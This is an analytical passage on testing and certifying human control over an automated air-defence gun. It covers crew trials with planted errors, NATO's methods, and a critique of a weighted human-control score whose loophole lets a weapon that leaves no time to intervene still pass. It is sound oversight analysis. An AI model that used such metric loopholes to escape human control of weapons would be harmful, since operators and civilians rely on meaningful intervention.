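Crews also learn during the test. Once operators have seen one friendly drone with a dead transmitter, they start looking for others. A test with 59 such drones shows how crews handle dead transmitters, but not how they handle flight plans on the screen that are a day old, so each kind of failure that could kill someone needs enough trials of its own.

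### People who expect failures

Operators in a test know they are being watched and usually guess why, so they check more than they would in ordinary service. Errors are also much more common in tests than in service, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Tests are therefore more likely to underestimate the share of errors that operators miss than to overestimate it.

Testers could make errors as rare as they are in service, but the test would take a long time. If the gun misclassifies one object in 200, operators have to judge 11,800 objects to see 59 errors. At 28 seconds per object, that is about 92 hours, or nearly eight hours for each of 12 crews. Even then, objects would arrive much faster than on a quiet night. At a base that sees ten objects a night, 11,800 objects would take more than three years.

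Airports avoid this problem with X-ray machines that can insert a fictitious weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, then notify the screener that it was a test. The gun's software could likewise show a simulated friendly drone labelled "hostile" during an ordinary shift, and the gun would not respond to the simulated track. Over a year, the base would learn how often tired operators catch an error they aren't expecting. An operator might mistake a real attacker for a test, so operators would have to treat every object as real, and simulated tracks would have to vanish as soon as the radar detected anything nearby.

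A project without that option can compare two groups of crews, one that meets an error in every third object and another that meets only one or two errors in a long session. If the first group catches 97 per cent of the errors and the second catches 80 per cent, the project should use the 80 per cent figure in its safety calculations. Even that figure may be optimistic, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of a real attack.

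### NATO's methods and the bow-tie model

The NATO research group HFM-330 looked beyond crew trials and identified 17 potential methods for securing human control, from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which draws on a NATO press release. The group also stressed that no universal solution exists. A buyer should treat the 17 methods as options to choose from, because a supplier could put effort into using 15 of them and still deliver a gun that fires before anyone can stop it.

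The group describes human control as part of a complex system of people and technology that needs attention throughout its life. Boardman and McNeish, who drew on the group's work, reproduce a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that divides oversight into three layers (governance, socio-technical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). For the gun, the nine boxes would include a legal review before deployment, monitoring for unexpected behaviour during it, and analysis of critical incidents afterwards. Filling in the boxes can expose gaps that crew trials don't, such as having nobody assigned to study near misses.

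Like sensors and reviewers, these layers need independent evidence. If the lawyers, the acceptance testers and the commander's instructors all rely on supplier trials that never included a friendly drone with a broken transmitter, all three will approve the gun without knowing about the error.

In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (2024), Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom belonged to HFM-330, put meaningful human control at the centre of a bow-tie-shaped map. The map runs from the individual person and a single human-machine system out to organisations, societies and the global environment. The name may confuse safety engineers, who use "bow tie" for a diagram with an accident in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

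The map is more useful for finding influences than for measuring them. An investigator could trace a missed intervention in the cabin back to the staffing plan that gave the operator a second job, and then to the budget behind that plan. But the model has no pass mark for any of these levels.

Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, whereas control of a well-trained police dog is both effective and meaningful. Crew trials mainly measure effectiveness. They can show that operators hit and spare what they intend to, but lawyers and commanders have to judge whether those intentions are right.

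Calls for ways to measure human control are widespread. Van Diggelen notes that the principle of human control can only be effective if there are more detailed standards for analysing, designing and evaluating it. NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises a symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, ends with a call for robust evaluation metrics.

### Why a single score is dangerous

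In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a single measure of human control for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions. Such a number would be convenient for buyers and treaty inspectors. It is a weighted sum of five scores, each from 0 to 1, for understanding the system (weight 0.25), predicting it (0.25), being able to override it (0.30), having time to intervene (0.10) and being able to audit it afterwards (0.10). They describe the weights as illustrative and say they found no published expert survey that would supply better ones for these dimensions.

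With these weights, a weapon that leaves no time to intervene can still score 0.90 (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10) if it is perfect in every other respect. That score includes the full 0.30 for an override that nobody has time to use. The pass mark is 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the set is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, so the weapon passes.

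Nayak and colleagues are partly aware of the problem. They note in a footnote that a weapon can have a high total despite a weak override, and they also require testers to compare the score on each dimension with its own reference value. For time, that value is π, so a weapon with a time score of zero would fail. But their draft treaty clause omits this check. Under the clause, a state must show two things to escape responsibility for harm: that the weapon's total exceeded the threshold, and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed parameters. A state could meet the first condition even with the weapon that leaves people no time to intervene.

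At a pass mark of 0.875 the loophole is narrow, because the other four scores must average more than 0.97. It widens as targets become less civilian. Nayak and colleagues' example of a well-governed defensive system scores 0.91. Without its points for time it would score 0.82, which fails at a π of 0.85 but passes easily at 0.50, where the pass mark is 0.63.

The separate minimums fall as well. If the most civilian-looking target has only a 5 per cent chance of being civilian, the minimums for understanding, prediction, time and audit are each 0.05. A weapon that scored 0.05 on all four and 0.94 on its override would pass both the total and the separate checks, although its users would hardly understand it and would have almost no time to stop it. Less risk to civilians may justify looser limits, but a weapon that nobody understands can also kill soldiers on its own side.

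The time score also doesn't account for how long an operator needs to intervene. It runs from 0, when an action becomes visible and irreversible at the same moment, to 1, when hours or more separate the two. The gun's 50 seconds would score close to 0 even if its operator needed only 39. A better measure would compare the time available with the time nearly all trained operators need.

Scores also vary with who assigns them. Nayak and colleagues used a language model to rate the same cases in three separate runs. The ratings agreed closely, though least on time. But all three runsscored the well-governed example at 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 threshold it had cleared on the original scores.

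Each of the six NATO dimensions needs a minimum standard, which a project can set using the tests described above. For time, the minimum could be that operators complete 95 per cent of interventions on ambiguous objects before the gun fires. For prediction, commanders might have to correctly predict the gun's behaviour in nine raids out of ten. A gun that misses any minimum fails, however well it does on the other dimensions. Buyers can then use total scores to compare the guns that meet every minimum.

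Test pilots have long used a scale built this way. Flemisch and colleagues point out that the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969, which runs from 1 to 10, centers on the question "Is it controllable?" A pilot who answers no must give the aircraft a 10, the worst rating, even if it handles well in level flight.

When a test sets a floor, a small scoring error can decide whether a gun passes, so borderline results call for more trials. A floor for time need not ban every weapon that acts too fast for live supervision, because the floor applies to whoever exercises control. If a gun fires within limits set in advance, that person is the commander, who must have time to set the limits properly and to change them between raids.

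### Certifying the weapon instead

In a 2019 article, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People make mistakes under time pressure and with poor information, so requiring them to make the final decision may lead to worse results than leaving it to a well-tested machine. In her view, the important human judgement comes earlier, when people decide after rigorous testing whether a weapon is good enough to use.

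Much of the evidence on attention and automation bias supports her. An operator who catches one error in ten adds little safety, and may lead everyone else to think they can test the gun less thoroughly. Her argument is strongest for very fast objects, which leave too little time for live control anyway.

But certification alone depends heavily on testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a gun misclassifies fewer than one friendly drone in 1,000, testers need 2,995 independent encounters without an error. They can simulate many of these, but a simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include. An enemy will also look for conditions that the certificate does not cover. An operator with a telephone can sometimes deal with a situation that no tester imagined, even if unreliable at catching routine errors.

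Certification also cannot resolve the legal dispute over whether people must verify the target in each attack. If they must, a certifier's approval of the gun two years earlier does not meet that requirement.

Testers can settle part of the disagreement by running the same raids with and without an operator. Suppose the gun alone would hit five of 100 friendly drones and let through two of 100 attackers, while with an operator it would hit two friendly drones and let through six attackers. The commander can then weigh three drones saved against four more attackers let through, and the better choice may differ between a base full of aircraft and a remote depot. If the operator prevents no mistaken hits and delays the gun, Cummings is right about that gun in those conditions. The certificate should cover the whole setup that was tested, including the crew's training, the display and the limits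 on automatic fire, because a classifier that is safe under one set of limits may be dangerous under another.

### When a result is out of date

A test result applies to the version, place and people tested. Boardman and McNeish want a system reassessed when engineers retrain its model, when the force uses it in a new environment or for a new purpose, and when someone connects it to other systems. A change in policy can also require reassessment. The table lists changes that should end the gun's authority to fire automatically until crews have passed a new test, along with suggested retests.

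| Change | What may no longer be true | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained classifier | Operators know which objects the gun gets wrong | Replay logged objects through both versions; run crew trials with the kinds of object whose labels changed |
| New sensor or display | Operators find the decisive facts in time | Time the whole sequence again; plant faults in the new equipment |
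| New terrain or traffic | The radar sees far enough; confidence figures are accurate | Measure the tracking range on site; run raids with local air traffic |
| New enemy tactics | The planted failures resemble real ones | Have an opposing team fly copies of the enemy's drones and use its tricks |
| New crews or fewer staff | The results apply to the people on duty | Give each new crew a short, unannounced set of failures at the new staffing level |
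| Connection to another weapon or network | A stop order reaches everything that it should | Plant one false track and try to stop every weapon that receives it |

The last row is easy to overlook because every part may have passed its own test. Flemisch and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the combined effects of many trading programs and other factors made the stock market collapse too fast for people to manage. Boardman and McNeish similarly warn that people may control each weapon individually but lose control of the combination.

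Replaying logged objects reduces the work of testing frequent updates. If the new classifier gives 9,970 of 10,000 logged objects the same label as the old one, engineers can concentrate on the other 30. If any of those is a friendly drone, crew trials are needed. Replay cannot show how operators will react to a changed screen or how the new version will handle an object that is not in the log.

Heijnen and colleagues describe four feedback loops (governance, design, development and operation) that run at different speeds, with each faster loop supplying evidence to the slower ones. They want validation to cover the whole human-AI system, including the trained people. For the gun, an error found in tonight's operation could lead to a narrower sector tomorrow, a new display in six months and a revised national standard in some years. Problems arise when the slow loops hold up the fast ones,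 for example when a base must wait for headquarters to approve a test before responding to a new enemy drone.

Boardman and McNeish consider rapid reassessment during an operation necessary but difficult. A base can prepare for it by keeping a standard set of recorded raids and planted failures that two crews can work through in an afternoon. A test this short can't prove a miss rate below 5 per cent, but it can reveal a large deterioration. Until a full test is possible, the commander can require approval for each shot or limit automatic fire to the conditions the old test covered.

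Some changes, such as an enemy's new tactic, come without notice, but the gun's log can provide a warning. If operators normally refuse two of every 100 targets, chance alone would produce a week with eight refusals in 100 only about once in 1,000 weeks. After such a week, the commander should find out whether the classifier, the traffic or the crew has changed. The commander should also investigate a fall in refusals to zero, because it could mean that the gun has improved or that the operators have stopped checking. Planting a few failures on the next shift would show which.
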